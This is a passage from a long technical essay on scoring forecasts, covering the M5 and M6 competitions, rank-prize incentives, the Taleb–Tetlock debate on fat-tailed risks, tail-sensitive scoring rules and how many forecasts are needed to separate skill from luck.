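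The score matches the bakery's losses exactly only if every missing loaf costs the same. If customers who find the shelves empty twice in a week never come back, the tenth missing loaf may cost far more than the first. A retailer also needs the result for the quantile that fits its own costs, because M5 averaged the score over all nine quantiles. A forecaster could do well overall through skill at the 2.5% quantile, which doesn't help this bakery.

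### Taleb's proposal for M5

Before M5, Taleb proposed that entrants should also forecast the highest and lowest values each series would reach, scored the same way as their other forecasts. A user's survival often depends on those extremes. The M5 organisers didn't adopt the idea, and the closest they came was asking for the 99.5% quantile for individual days.

Gneiting's question about the target matters here too. Under absolute error, the best forecast of a maximum is its median, so a firm that held reserves equal to a perfect forecast would run short half the time. For fat-tailed quantities, the median is also far below the mean. If 28 independent daily values come from a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.16, the largest has a median of about 25 and a mean of about 120.

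The proposal would therefore have made forecasters think about extremes without giving users the figure they need to survive them. A pinball loss applied to the maximum, for example at the 99% quantile, would suit a firm setting its reserves much better, although testing such forecasts takes many periods. Scores designed for the tails are another option.

### M6: forecasts and portfolios side by side

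None of these contests showed whether better forecasts led to better decisions. M6, which ran from March 2022 to February 2023 with $300,000 in prizes, tested this by scoring both forecasts and investment decisions. It covered 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds (funds that investors can buy and sell like shares) over 12 rounds of four weeks. In each round, the assets were ranked by return and divided into five groups of 20. Teams gave the probability that each asset would end up in each group, and stated what fraction of an imaginary fund they would use to buy it or sell it short.

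The organisers graded the probabilities with the *ranked probability score* (RPS). For one asset,

RPS = (1/5) Σ (F_j − O_j)², summed over groups 1 to 5,

where F_j is the stated probability of group j or a lower one, and O_j is 1 if the asset ended up there and 0 if it did not. Suppose a team gives the five groups probabilities of 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%. It scores 0.028 if the asset lands in the fourth group, 0.148 if it lands in the fifth and 0.468 if it lands in the first. Lower is better, so the score penalises a near miss less than a bad one.

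Each term in the sum is a Brier score for the event "group j or lower". The RPS is therefore proper and scores the whole set of probabilities. It suits someone who bets fixed sums on which assets will outperform others. It doesn't suit someone who owns the assets, because a share in the top group counts the same whether it gained 10% or 100%.

The benchmark gave every group a probability of 20%. Since a fifth of the assets must end up in each group, its RPS is 0.16 in every round, apart from ties, whichever assets are in which group.

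M6 scored portfolios by dividing their total return by the standard deviation of their daily returns, a measure similar to the Sharpe ratio. Halving every position leaves this ratio almost unchanged, so it measures return per unit of risk rather than the amount of money made. The benchmark was an equal investment in all 100 assets.

Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark and 11 beat both. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, the expected number beating both would be 38 × 47 / 163, or about 11.

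The correlation between the two scores was 0.04 among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts instead of copying the benchmark. *The M6 forecasting competition* also gives an R² of 0.099 between the forecasting and investment ranks, so one set of ranks explains about a tenth of the variation in the other. It attributes this figure to "the top teams" without defining the group. Among the top 20% of teams by combined rank, the correlation was 0.7, but choosing teams by combined rank can itself create a correlation between the two scores.

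The connection was weak partly because there was little forecasting skill to exploit. The best teams improved on the benchmark's RPS by less than 2.5%. Even the 38 teams that beat the benchmark were overconfident. When they gave a group more than a 30% chance, it came up less often than they predicted. Many teams also lost interest. Only 26 of the 163 made a new submission in every round, and 39 never updated their first one.

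The organisers blame the contest's design too. It offered separate prizes for forecasting and investing, so a team could concentrate on one and ignore the other. They also found that teams took more risk than their forecasts justified, and that poor portfolio construction added a large random element to returns. But the teams didn't ignore their forecasts completely. The organisers worked out which forecasts would have justified each portfolio, and these had an average correlation of 0.32 with the forecasts the team had submitted.

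To see what the forecasts could have earned, the organisers rebuilt the portfolios using each team's forecasts and a statistical model of risk. The table shows median annualised results, with submissions sorted by forecast accuracy.

| Forecast accuracy | Return, team's portfolio | Return, rebuilt | Return-to-risk ratio, team's portfolio | Return-to-risk ratio, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −12.4% | −20.9% | −1.4 | −2.8 |
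| Middle fifth | 2.5% | −0.1% | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Highest fifth | 16.5% | 25.4% | 2.5 | 4.3 |

Following the forecasts more closely made good ones more profitable and bad ones more costly. This is reasonable evidence that the lack of a link between forecast accuracy and investment returns in M6 was partly due to how teams used their forecasts. It doesn't show that the teams could have made more money, since nobody knew at the time which fifth a forecast would fall into.

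### How much of the M6 ranking was luck

The best portfolios in M6 returned about 30% in a year when the benchmark gained 0.5%. The organisers had acknowledged that a one-year contest could not properly account for fat tails (International Institute of Forecasters, *Announcing the M6 Forecasting Competition*, 2022). In *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024), Staněk asked whether the results showed any differences in skill.

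He tested the hypothesis that every team had the same expected return-to-risk ratio. The standard test is useless for so many teams over so short a period. In his simulations of contests between 163 equally skilled teams, it wrongly indicated a difference in skill every time. He recalibrated it by randomly reversing teams' positions, turning purchases into short sales and vice versa. The corrected test gave a p-value of 0.926, so if all the teams had been equally skilled, their results would have differed at least this much about 93% of the time.

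Random portfolios produced equally extreme results. In Staněk's simulations, the ratio that put a team in the top 1% averaged 29.8, while the actual figure in M6 was 26.2. (These ratios look enormous because they divide a year's return by the standard deviation of a single day.)

The test doesn't prove that the teams were equally skilled, because a year is too short to reveal even a large difference. Staněk simulated a team whose foresight gave it nearly twice the expected ratio of an equal investment in every asset, and it finished in the top ten only 15% of the time.

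*Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (Schneider, Rankin and colleagues, 2024) regraded the portfolios with measures that professional investors use. The choice of benchmark alone could change whether most teams appeared successful. Only 28% of teams earned more than an equal investment in all 100 assets, but about 69% did at least as well as the S&P 500 index, which fell by 4.4% over the period.

One of their measures is the *maximum drawdown*, the largest percentage fall from a peak to a later low. They give the example of two funds that start at $100. One goes to $110, $200, $100 and $150, and the other to $95, $90, $85 and $80. The first made money but had a drawdown of 50%, while the second lost money and had a drawdown of only 20%. The measure suits investors who would have to sell after a large fall. It suits others less well, because it can rank a fund that loses money steadily above a volatile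 one that makes money. In M6 the median drawdown was 16% and the worst was 47%.

Schneider and colleagues also found that most teams did not beat randomly chosen portfolios by a statistically significant margin, whether or not those portfolios included short sales. They tried following the teams with the best recent results and concluded that skill was hard to identify. This agrees with Staněk's result, and both are reasons for caution about hiring a contest winner.

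### What prizes for rank do to honest forecasts

Forecasters maximize their expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Contest entrants, however, usually want to finish first rather than maximize their expected score.

Suppose ten people forecast one event, all of them believe it has a 70% chance, and the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten say 70%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning the prize in a random draw. If one of them says 71% instead, that person wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.2101. If the other nine then move to 72%, the person still at 71% wins whenever the event doesn't happen, a 30% chance, compared with about 8% for each of the nine. Entrants therefore gain by being more extreme than the others, or just by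 being different from them.

M6 had the same problem in its investment contest, where entrants had none of their own money at stake and the team that came last lost no more than the team that came sixth. Staněk worked out how a team with no ability to predict returns should play for first place. Most teams were mainly buying assets, so the team should start by selling most assets short, which makes its results differ from everyone else's. If it gets ahead, it should switch to buying, so that its rivals' gains are also its own. If it falls far behind, it should keep selling short and hope that prices collapse.

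He then entered this strategy and others in 100,000 simulated contests against 162 typical teams. Each team would win 0.6% of the time by luck alone.

| Strategy | Expected return-to-risk ratio | Chance of first place | Chance of a top-20 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix of purchases and short sales | 2.96 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Equal investment in every asset | 6.37 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Some real foresight | 11.76 | 1.5% | 26.9% |
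| Playing for first place | −6.78 | 1.9% | 12.6% |

The strategy with the worst expected result was the most likely to win, but it also came last, or nearly last, far more often than the others. An equal investment in every asset had more than twice the expected ratio of a random mix but almost no chance of winning, because its results were too close to those of the other teams. When Staněk replaced his simplified market with returns and portfolios drawn from M6, a team playing for first place won 5.9% of the time.

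In the real competition, as he predicted, teams at both the top and the bottom of the table sold short more than those in the middle. M6 awarded 25 top-five places across its four quarterly rankings and the final one, and teams with more short sales than the median took 24 of them. In the published version, Staněk (2025) reports that heavier use of short sales went with more than eight times the chance of a top place. A falling market doesn't explain this, since the pattern also held in the last quarter, when prices rose. But the teams may have had other reasons for selling short, so the figures don't show that they did so to gain a high rank.

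Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, report that this kind of misreporting also occurs in other real contests. Organisers could avoid it by paying every entrant according to their score, but one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments. Witkowski and colleagues' solution is to keep the single prize and award it by a weighted lottery. Suppose n people forecast one event, and convert their scores to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), for example by subtracting the Brier score from 1. Each person's chance of winning is

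1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

These chances always add up to 1. Each person's chance rises linearly with their own score, so the forecast with the best expected score also gives the best chance of the prize. Under a proper score, that is the honest forecast. In the example with ten people, someone who said 100% instead of their honest 70% would reduce their chance from 10% to 9.1%.

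With many events, the organisers hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe if the events are independent, but chance plays a larger part. On a single event, a forecaster with a perfect score facing nine people with the worst possible score would win the lottery only 20% of the time, so the contest needs a great many events before the best forecaster is likely to win.

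## Scoring forecasts of rare events whose damage has no ceiling

M6 produced new results every four weeks, but someone who forecasts pandemics, wars or catastrophic floods may wait decades for a single result, and that event may do more harm than all the earlier ones combined. Taleb and Tetlock have debated in the *International Journal of Forecasting* whether forecasting tournaments are useful for such risks.

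### The argument between Taleb and Tetlock

In the first months of COVID-19, research groups published single-number forecasts of the pandemic's course, and critics attacked the ones that proved wrong. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) argued that both the forecasters and their critics were mistaken, because even a number that came true would have described the risk poorly.

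Their main reason is that Cirillo and Taleb had estimated the tail index of pandemic deaths at less than 1. At that level the theoretical mean is infinite, so the average death toll of past pandemics does not converge as more are added, and there is no finite mean to forecast. As a rule of thumb, they treat anything with a tail index of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. Cirillo repeats the rule in a section of the review *Forecasting* (2020). The rule applies to forecasts of averages, not to forecasts of the probability that a quantity will exceed a given level.

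Small errors in an epidemic's estimated growth rate also lead to large errors in the forecast number of cases. If 100 cases grow continuously at 10% a day, there are about 2,000 after 30 days, but at 12% there are about 3,700. Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. In June 2020 the US health official Anthony Fauci warned that infections could reach 100,000 a day. If such a warning leads people to take precautions that keep the number low, it would score poorly for accuracy even though it helped prevent infections.

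Taleb and his co-authors would instead study the tail with *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest observations. Dutch engineers, for example, build dykes for extreme sea levels, including some higher than any on record. For risks that spread and threaten survival, they demand evidence of safety before anyone relaxes precautions. They call the use of forecasting tournaments to assess tail risks a "masquerade".

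Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments, which asked near-term questions about events 10% to 90% likely, were not designed for that purpose. They also pointed out that Taleb had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments in *The Black Swan* for showing that political experts were poorly calibrated, and that those tournaments had used Brier scores too.

Their stronger argument concerns when to sound an alarm. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some risk claims are frivolous, and somebody has to decide which ones. A precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $10 trillion loss is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 0.01%. If the possible loss has no limit, the threshold falls to zero, and anyone with a frightening story about genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator could block them. Rejecting such a story means judging it too improbable, even if nobody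 states a number.

In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues said that a word such as "war" does not define an event, since a war can kill 200 people or a million. A forecaster must choose a number of deaths, K, and estimate the probability, P, of exceeding it. They then showed that with a Pareto tail, the K that matches a given P is proportional to P^(−1/α), so K grows without limit as P approaches zero. If α = 0.5, halving P makes K four times as large.

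The reply describes an uncertain probability with a beta distribution, whose parameter *a* is roughly the number of past events behind the estimate. The average K is finite only if α > 1/*a*. If an estimate of 1% rests on one event, the average is infinite for any α of 1 or less. But if it rests on ten events in 1,000 trials and α = 0.8, the average K is only about 16% above the value that matches 1% exactly. The result is therefore a serious warning about probabilities based on almost no data. It matters most to someone like a dyke engineer, who starts with an acceptable probability and has to work out the height that matches it.

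Taleb and his co-authors accept that people can forecast the probability of exceeding a threshold, and that the Brier score suits such forecasts. Tetlock and his colleagues expect their methods to lose power as events become rarer, and say it may take centuries to discover who is well calibrated about the rarest. Nobody has tested whether the ways of selecting and training forecasters that worked in tournaments also work for tail risks, or how rare an event can be before skill disappears. Taleb and his co-authors have not compared forecasters' scores on probabilities with their results on open-ended exposures.

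Another question in the 2023 reply is whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. For most users it would not. But suppose 17% is correct, many users each have $1 billion at stake, and their action thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The average saving per user is half the squared error times the stake, or 0.02²/2 × $1 billion = $200,000, and all of it goes to users with thresholds between 15% and 17%. This calculation treats each user's possible loss as fixed, an assumption Taleb rejects.

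### How many thresholds are enough

The 2023 reply includes an identity that is useful to both sides. If X is the damage,

expected tail loss = K · P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, taken from K to infinity.

The first term is the shortcut of multiplying the threshold K by the probability that damage exceeds it. This counts only the first K dollars of each disaster above the threshold. The second term counts each further dollar, weighted by the probability that the damage reaches it.

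Taleb and colleagues use the identity to argue against the shortcut, but it also shows that the right probabilities for every threshold from K upwards are enough to calculate the expected loss. Taleb had acknowledged in 2020 that an infinite series of yes-or-no bets could reproduce an open-ended payoff, but objected that this would turn a prediction market into an ordinary financial market.

A tournament can ask about only a few thresholds. Take the town with a 1% chance each year of flood damage above $10 million. For a Pareto tail, the share of the expected tail loss that lies beyond the highest threshold asked about, M, is

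(1/α) · (K/M)^(α−1).

| Highest threshold asked about | α = 3 | α = 1.5 | α = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 33% | 67% | 86% |
| $100 million | 0.3% | 21% | 60% |
| $1 billion | 0.003% | 7% | 41% |
| $10 billion | under 0.001% | 2% | 29% |

With a tail exponent α of 3, questions about damage up to $100 million cover nearly all of the expected loss. When α is 1.16, the expected loss is $725,000 a year, and the same questions leave out 60% of it, or about $432,000. Reducing the missing share to 5% would require a question about damage above $500 trillion.

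No town can lose that much, so the ceiling matters in practice. If everything in the town is worth $1 billion, the integral stops there and the expected loss falls to $426,000. The ceiling matters even more when the tail index α is below 1. At α = 0.5, if the ceiling is high, about two-thirds of the expected loss comes from the part of the integral between a tenth of the ceiling and the ceiling.

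The thresholds also need to be close together. If each is double the one before and α = 1.16, the probabilities of exceeding two neighbouring thresholds determine the expected loss between them only to within a factor of 2.2. Beyond the last threshold, someone has to assume a shape for the tail. Forecasters could therefore supply probabilities for the sizes they can judge, and extreme value theory could supply the rest. Tetlock and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, but Taleb and colleagues deny that they are.

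### Scoring a whole distribution

An evaluator can score all the thresholds at once with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). Let F(z) be the stated probability that the damage will be z or less, and let y be the actual damage. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the damage was z or less and 0 if it was more. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, much as M6's ranked probability score did for five groups. Lower is better.

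Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of no damage and a 50% chance of $10 million in damage. If there is no damage, the squared error is 0.25 at every threshold up to $10 million, so the CRPS is $2.5 million. If the damage is $30 million, the CRPS is $22.5 million, because the forecaster had ruled out anything above $10 million and the extra $20 million counts in full. The CRPS is in the same units as the damage and has no upper limit, so it partly answers Taleb's complaint that scores ignore size.

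However, it penalises errors in the tail very lightly. The expected penalty is the Brier score's squared error in the probability, summed over all thresholds. In the town with α = 1.16, imagine a rival forecaster who gives the correct probabilities up to $100 million but says damage can never exceed that. This forecast misses $432,000 a year of expected loss. The expected penalty is

∫ P(X > x)² dx, taken from $100 million to infinity, = $36.

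Even a perfect forecaster would expect a score of about $624,000 from the thresholds above $10 million alone, so the rival's $36 would be impossible to notice.

### Why evaluators should not look only at disasters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why it backfires to score forecasters only when a disaster happens. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and the outcomes follow a standard bell curve. One forecaster, the perfect one, knows the predictable part, a second knows only the overall bell curve, and a third, the extremist, adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast.

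| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall bell curve | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but does best on the extreme outcomes. Noise accounts for two-thirds of the variance in this example, so most extreme outcomes are due more to noise than to anything predictable. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. With much less noise, the perfect forecaster would do best on the extreme outcomes too.

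After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers judged economists by whether they had predicted it, and celebrated the few who had. An Italian court went further after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, and sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for manslaughter over the failure to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

If forecasters know they will be judged only on disasters, their best strategy is to forecast a disaster every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the everyday example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager reviews the forecasts only for such days, they will look too low even if they are well calibrated. Lerch and colleagues recommend choosing days by their forecast instead, so the manager should review every day with a high forecast, including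 those when strawberries were left over.

An evaluator who cares mainly about extremes can use the *threshold-weighted CRPS*:

∫ w(z) · (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz.

The weight w(z) depends on the threshold z, not on the outcome. For example, it could be 1 above $10 million and 0 below. Years without a great flood still count, so someone who predicts one every year scores badly in most of them. The score is proper, and with a weight of 1 above the level that 5% of outcomes exceed, it ranks the extremist last in the table.

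But it barely distinguishes the perfect forecaster from the one who knows only the overall bell curve. It wouldn't expose the town's rival forecaster either, because ignoring the lower thresholds leaves the $36 penalty unchanged. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues compared a correct bell-curve forecast with one whose tails were too fat. At extreme thresholds, a test based on the ordinary log score distinguished them much better than tests based on weighted scores. The two curves also differed in the middle, so an evaluator who looked only at the tail missed useful evidence.

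### Scoring a quantile with the loss beyond it

Banks and insurers often want to know the loss v that they will exceed in only 1% of years, and the average loss e in those years, called the *expected shortfall*. In the town with α = 1.16, v is $10 million and e is $72.5 million, so the expected tail loss is 1% of e, or $725,000.

The pinball loss can grade v, but no score can grade e alone. An example using the average loss in the worst half of cases shows why. One gamble always loses $1, and another loses $2 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so the average in the worst half is $1 for both. If a coin toss decides which gamble is played, the combined gamble loses $2 an eighth of the time and $1 half the time, so the average in its worst half is $1.25. A valid score would have to favour an answer of $1 over $1.25 for each gamble. It would then also favour $1 for the combination,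 where the correct answer is $1.25.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, prove that a score can grade the two numbers together. One of the scores in their family, rewritten for losses, is

score = ln e + [v + max(x − v, 0)/p] / e,

where x is the actual loss, p is the chance of exceeding v (here 1%), and lower is better. The expected value of the square bracket is lowest when v is correct, and it then equals the true expected shortfall, e*. That leaves ln e + e*/e, which is lowest when e = e*.

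This score penalizes the rival who ruled out damage above $100 million, because that forecaster would state the correct v but an e of only $29.3 million.

| | Stated e | Score in a year with damage below $10 million | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecaster | $72.5 million | 4.42 | 5.28 |
| Rival | $29.3 million | 3.72 | 5.85 |

The expected scores now differ by more than 10%. But the rival scores better in 99 years out of 100, so an evaluator may have to wait a long time for the correct forecaster to take the lead. A single $60 million flood would outweigh about 144 quiet years.

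Both this score and the CRPS require a finite mean. If Taleb's estimates for pandemics and wars are right, an evaluator can use either score only after setting a ceiling on the damage.

### How much of the tail a score can detect

Some users want to know the tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under mild conditions no score can grade a stated tail index, even if the forecaster also reports other numbers. Asking forecasters for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem.

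Two forecasts can have almost the same expected score but very different tail indices. Suppose the true distribution has a tail index of 3, and a forecaster mixes it with a 0.1% share of a distribution whose tail index is 1.1. For large enough losses, the fatter tail dominates, so the mixture has a tail index of 1.1. If the forecaster makes the share smaller, the tail index remains 1.1, but the expected penalty under any proper score shrinks towards zero.

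This matters less than it may seem to someone who needs an expected loss, because a tiny share of a fatter tail also adds little to that loss, provided the fatter tail has a finite mean. Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that users often need a high quantile or an expected shortfall, both of which are easier to score. The town's rival forecaster is a more practical worry, because that forecaster gets the expected loss wrong by $432,000 but is penalized $36.

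The problem also affects recent AI models that predict whole distributions from tables of data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates such models with proper scores, warns that models with similar scores can predict different tails. It adds that evaluating forecasts of rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

### Grading yes-or-no warnings

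Many warnings are yes or no, and the usual measures of their quality stop being informative as events become rarer. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, examined 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. The Kuipers score is H − F, where H is the share of events predicted and F is the share of non-events with a false alarm. As the rainfall threshold rose, H and F both fell towards zero, so the score must too.

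Ferro and Stephenson therefore measure how quickly H falls compared with F. Their *extremal dependence index* is

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

It is 0 for random warnings, for which H = F, and approaches 1 as false alarms disappear. A symmetric version, SEDI, also takes account of missed events and correct "no" forecasts:

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)].

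| | H | F | Kuipers score | EDI | SEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 50% | 12.5% | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Extreme rain | 10% | 0.1% | 0.099 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

In this invented example, the Kuipers score falls by nearly three-quarters, while the new indices hardly change. The new indices depend only on H and F, so a change in how often the event happens doesn't alter them by itself. If H stays at 55% and F at 5% while the event's frequency rises from 10% to 30%, the EDI stays at 0.67, but an older index falls from 0.59 to 0.34.

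Tetlock and colleagues suggest these indices for tail risks. The indices could help show how far forecasting skill extends as events become rarer, which hasn't been tested. But under them, missing a flood that does $11 million of damage counts the same as missing one that does $1 billion, so they can't replace a score for the expected loss.

### Cross-checking forecasts of existential risk

Researchers can't score forecasts of human extinction by waiting for the outcome, but they can check whether the same forecasters are accurate about other things. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers.

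In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. But over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Judging them on the AI questions alone would repeat the mistake of choosing questions by their outcome. Experts were further off on the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 a kilogram. They had expected $3.50, and superforecasters $4.50.

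Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, on which anyone who expects nothing unusual scores well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend formula.

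The researchers then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. A reader can't use these short-term scores to decide whose long-term estimates to believe. The result is consistent with Taleb's view that skill at ordinary probabilities may not carry over to the tails, but it doesn't test that view, because nobody knows which long-term estimates are right. Thirty-eight questions are also a small sample for measuring individual skill. The next questions will have answers in 2030, when the researchers plan to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about the long-term risks.

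## How many forecasts are needed before a score can be trusted

Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure one person's skill, and the one-year M6 contest was too short to separate skill from luck. The number of forecasts needed depends on how large a difference the evaluator wants to detect and how much a single result varies by chance.

Let d be the true average difference per forecast and s the standard deviation of a single result. After n independent results, the average has a standard error of s/√n. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists has to ignore any average within 1.96 standard errors of zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (a *power* of 80%), d must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. So d = 2.8 × s/√n, and

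n = (2.8 × s / d)².

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many forecasts.

### Hit rates and fixed-sum bets

Near 50%, the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong call is 0.5. To tell a forecaster who is right 55% of the time from a coin toss, an evaluator needs

n = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 784 calls.

A forecaster who is right 60% of the time needs 196 calls, but one who is right 51% of the time needs 19,600. With 100 calls, the forecaster who is right 55% of the time would have only a 17% chance of passing the test, so failing it would be weak evidence that they lacked skill. Agent-1, the trading agent whose hit rate was 2.1 points below its break-even rate, had made 1,507 of the roughly 4,400 trades needed to show that the shortfall was real.

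Profit on $1 contracts takes just as many bets to judge as a hit rate. If a contract costs 50 cents and the event has a 55% chance, a buyer gains 5 cents on average with a standard deviation of about 50 cents, so it again takes nearly 800 independent bets of equal size to detect the edge. Profit and loss requires more data than a hit rate only when the payoffs are more uneven than this.

### Brier scores on the same questions

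Suppose an event has a true probability p, a perfect forecaster says p, and a second forecaster says p + δ. If x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the difference between their squared errors is

(p + δ − x)² − (p − x)² = δ² + 2δ(p − x).

The average of the last term is zero, so the second forecaster is worse by δ² on average. The standard deviation of the difference is 2δ√(p(1 − p)), which gives

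n = (2.8 × 2δ√(p(1 − p)) / δ²)² = 31.4 × p(1 − p) / δ².

At p = 0.5, detecting an error of 10 percentage points takes 784 questions, and detecting an error of 5 points takes about 3,100. Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed because the more accurate forecaster's score advantage shrinks with the square of the error, while the noise shrinks only in proportion to it.

These numbers assume that both people answered the same questions. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, points out that the part of an expected score that depends only on the events, p(1 − p), is then the same for both and cancels out. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 5% and 95%, detecting an error of 10 points takes about 525 shared questions, or about 6,700 questions each if the two people answer separate random sets.

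In practice nobody knows p, so an evaluator has to estimate d and s from the differences in score on each question. The parts of a score can also need different numbers of forecasts to become reliable. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) found in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* that surveys of expected inflation can differ significantly in discrimination (called resolution in Murphy's formula) even when their overall scores don't.

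People who run tournaments usually recommend far fewer than 525 questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) advises organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that close within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2%. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter post by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, also says it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

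The two sets of numbers are compatible, because 100 shared questions are enough to detect an error of about 23 points. That many questions will distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one, but usually not a very good one from a good one. In Aldous's simulations of 100-question tournaments, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time, and one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time.

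### Years of profit and loss

For a trader, d/s is the Sharpe ratio, so the number of years needed is (2.8 / yearly Sharpe ratio)². If returns are close to a bell curve, a trader with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 31 years of results, one with a ratio of 1 needs about eight, and one with a ratio of 2 needs about two.

Recording the returns more often doesn't reduce the number of years needed. A yearly ratio of 0.5 is a monthly ratio of 0.5/√12 = 0.144, and (2.8/0.144)² is about 376 months, which is again 31 years.

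Lopsided returns change the answer because they distort the Sharpe ratio, as López de Prado (2017) points out in *The Sharp Razor*. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, therefore calculate a *minimum track record length*, the number of periods after which a measured ratio is significantly above a chosen benchmark:

n = 1 + [1 − skew × SR + ((kurt − 1)/4) × SR²] × (z / (SR − SR*))².

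Here SR is the measured ratio per period, SR* is the benchmark, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Skewness (*skew*) is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses. Kurtosis (*kurt*) is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns account for more of the variation. For a bell curve, the term in square brackets is close to 1.

The table applies the formula to monthly returns with a yearly ratio of 0.5 and a benchmark of zero.

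| Monthly returns | Skewness | Kurtosis | Minimum track record | Record for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0 | 3 | 11 years | 32 years |
| Occasional large gains | +2 | 10 | 8 years | 24 years |
| Occasional large losses | −2 | 10 | 15 years | 42 years |
| A fixed gain, with a 1% chance of a crash | −9.8 | 98 | 32 years | 92 years |

The minimum record is much shorter because it starts from a ratio already measured. A manager whose true ratio is 0.5 will have a measured ratio below 0.5, and so fail the test after 11 years, about half the time. The last column uses 2.8 instead of 1.645 to make passing more likely.

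The last row is only a rough guide, since 32 years would contain about four crashes. The formula also needs the true skewness, which a record without a crash doesn't show. If the skewness is estimated from such a record, the formula gives the shortest waiting time for the most dangerous strategy. Anyone assessing a fund that might have a manufactured record should therefore estimate the skewness from the fund's positions.

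### When a few results dominate the average

The formula n = (2.8 × s/d)² fails when s is infinite, as it is for a tail index of 2 or less. If P(X > K) = K^(−α), about one observation in n exceeds n^(1/α), so that is roughly the size of the largest. For α between 1 and 2, the few largest observations cause most of the error in the total. Dividing by n gives the typical error of the average, which is proportional to

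n^(1/α) / n = n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

To halve the error, an evaluator must multiply the amount of data by 2^(α/(α−1)).

| Distribution | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | 4 times as much |
| α = 1.5 | 8 times |
| α = 1.25 | 32 times |
| α = 1.16 | about 150 times |
| α = 1.1 | about 2,000 times |

The exponent α/(α−1) is also the ratio of the true expected payoff to the shortcut estimate, which multiplies a threshold by the probability of exceeding it. So the tails that make the shortcut least accurate also require the most data to estimate the true payoff. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and no amount of data is enough to estimate it.

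The average of a sample from a fat-tailed distribution is also usually below the true mean. For example, a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.16 has a true mean of 7.25. Half of all samples of 1,000 contain nothing above 529, and those samples average about 4.6. An insurer that set its premiums from such a sample of claims would charge about 37% too little.

### Taleb's κ

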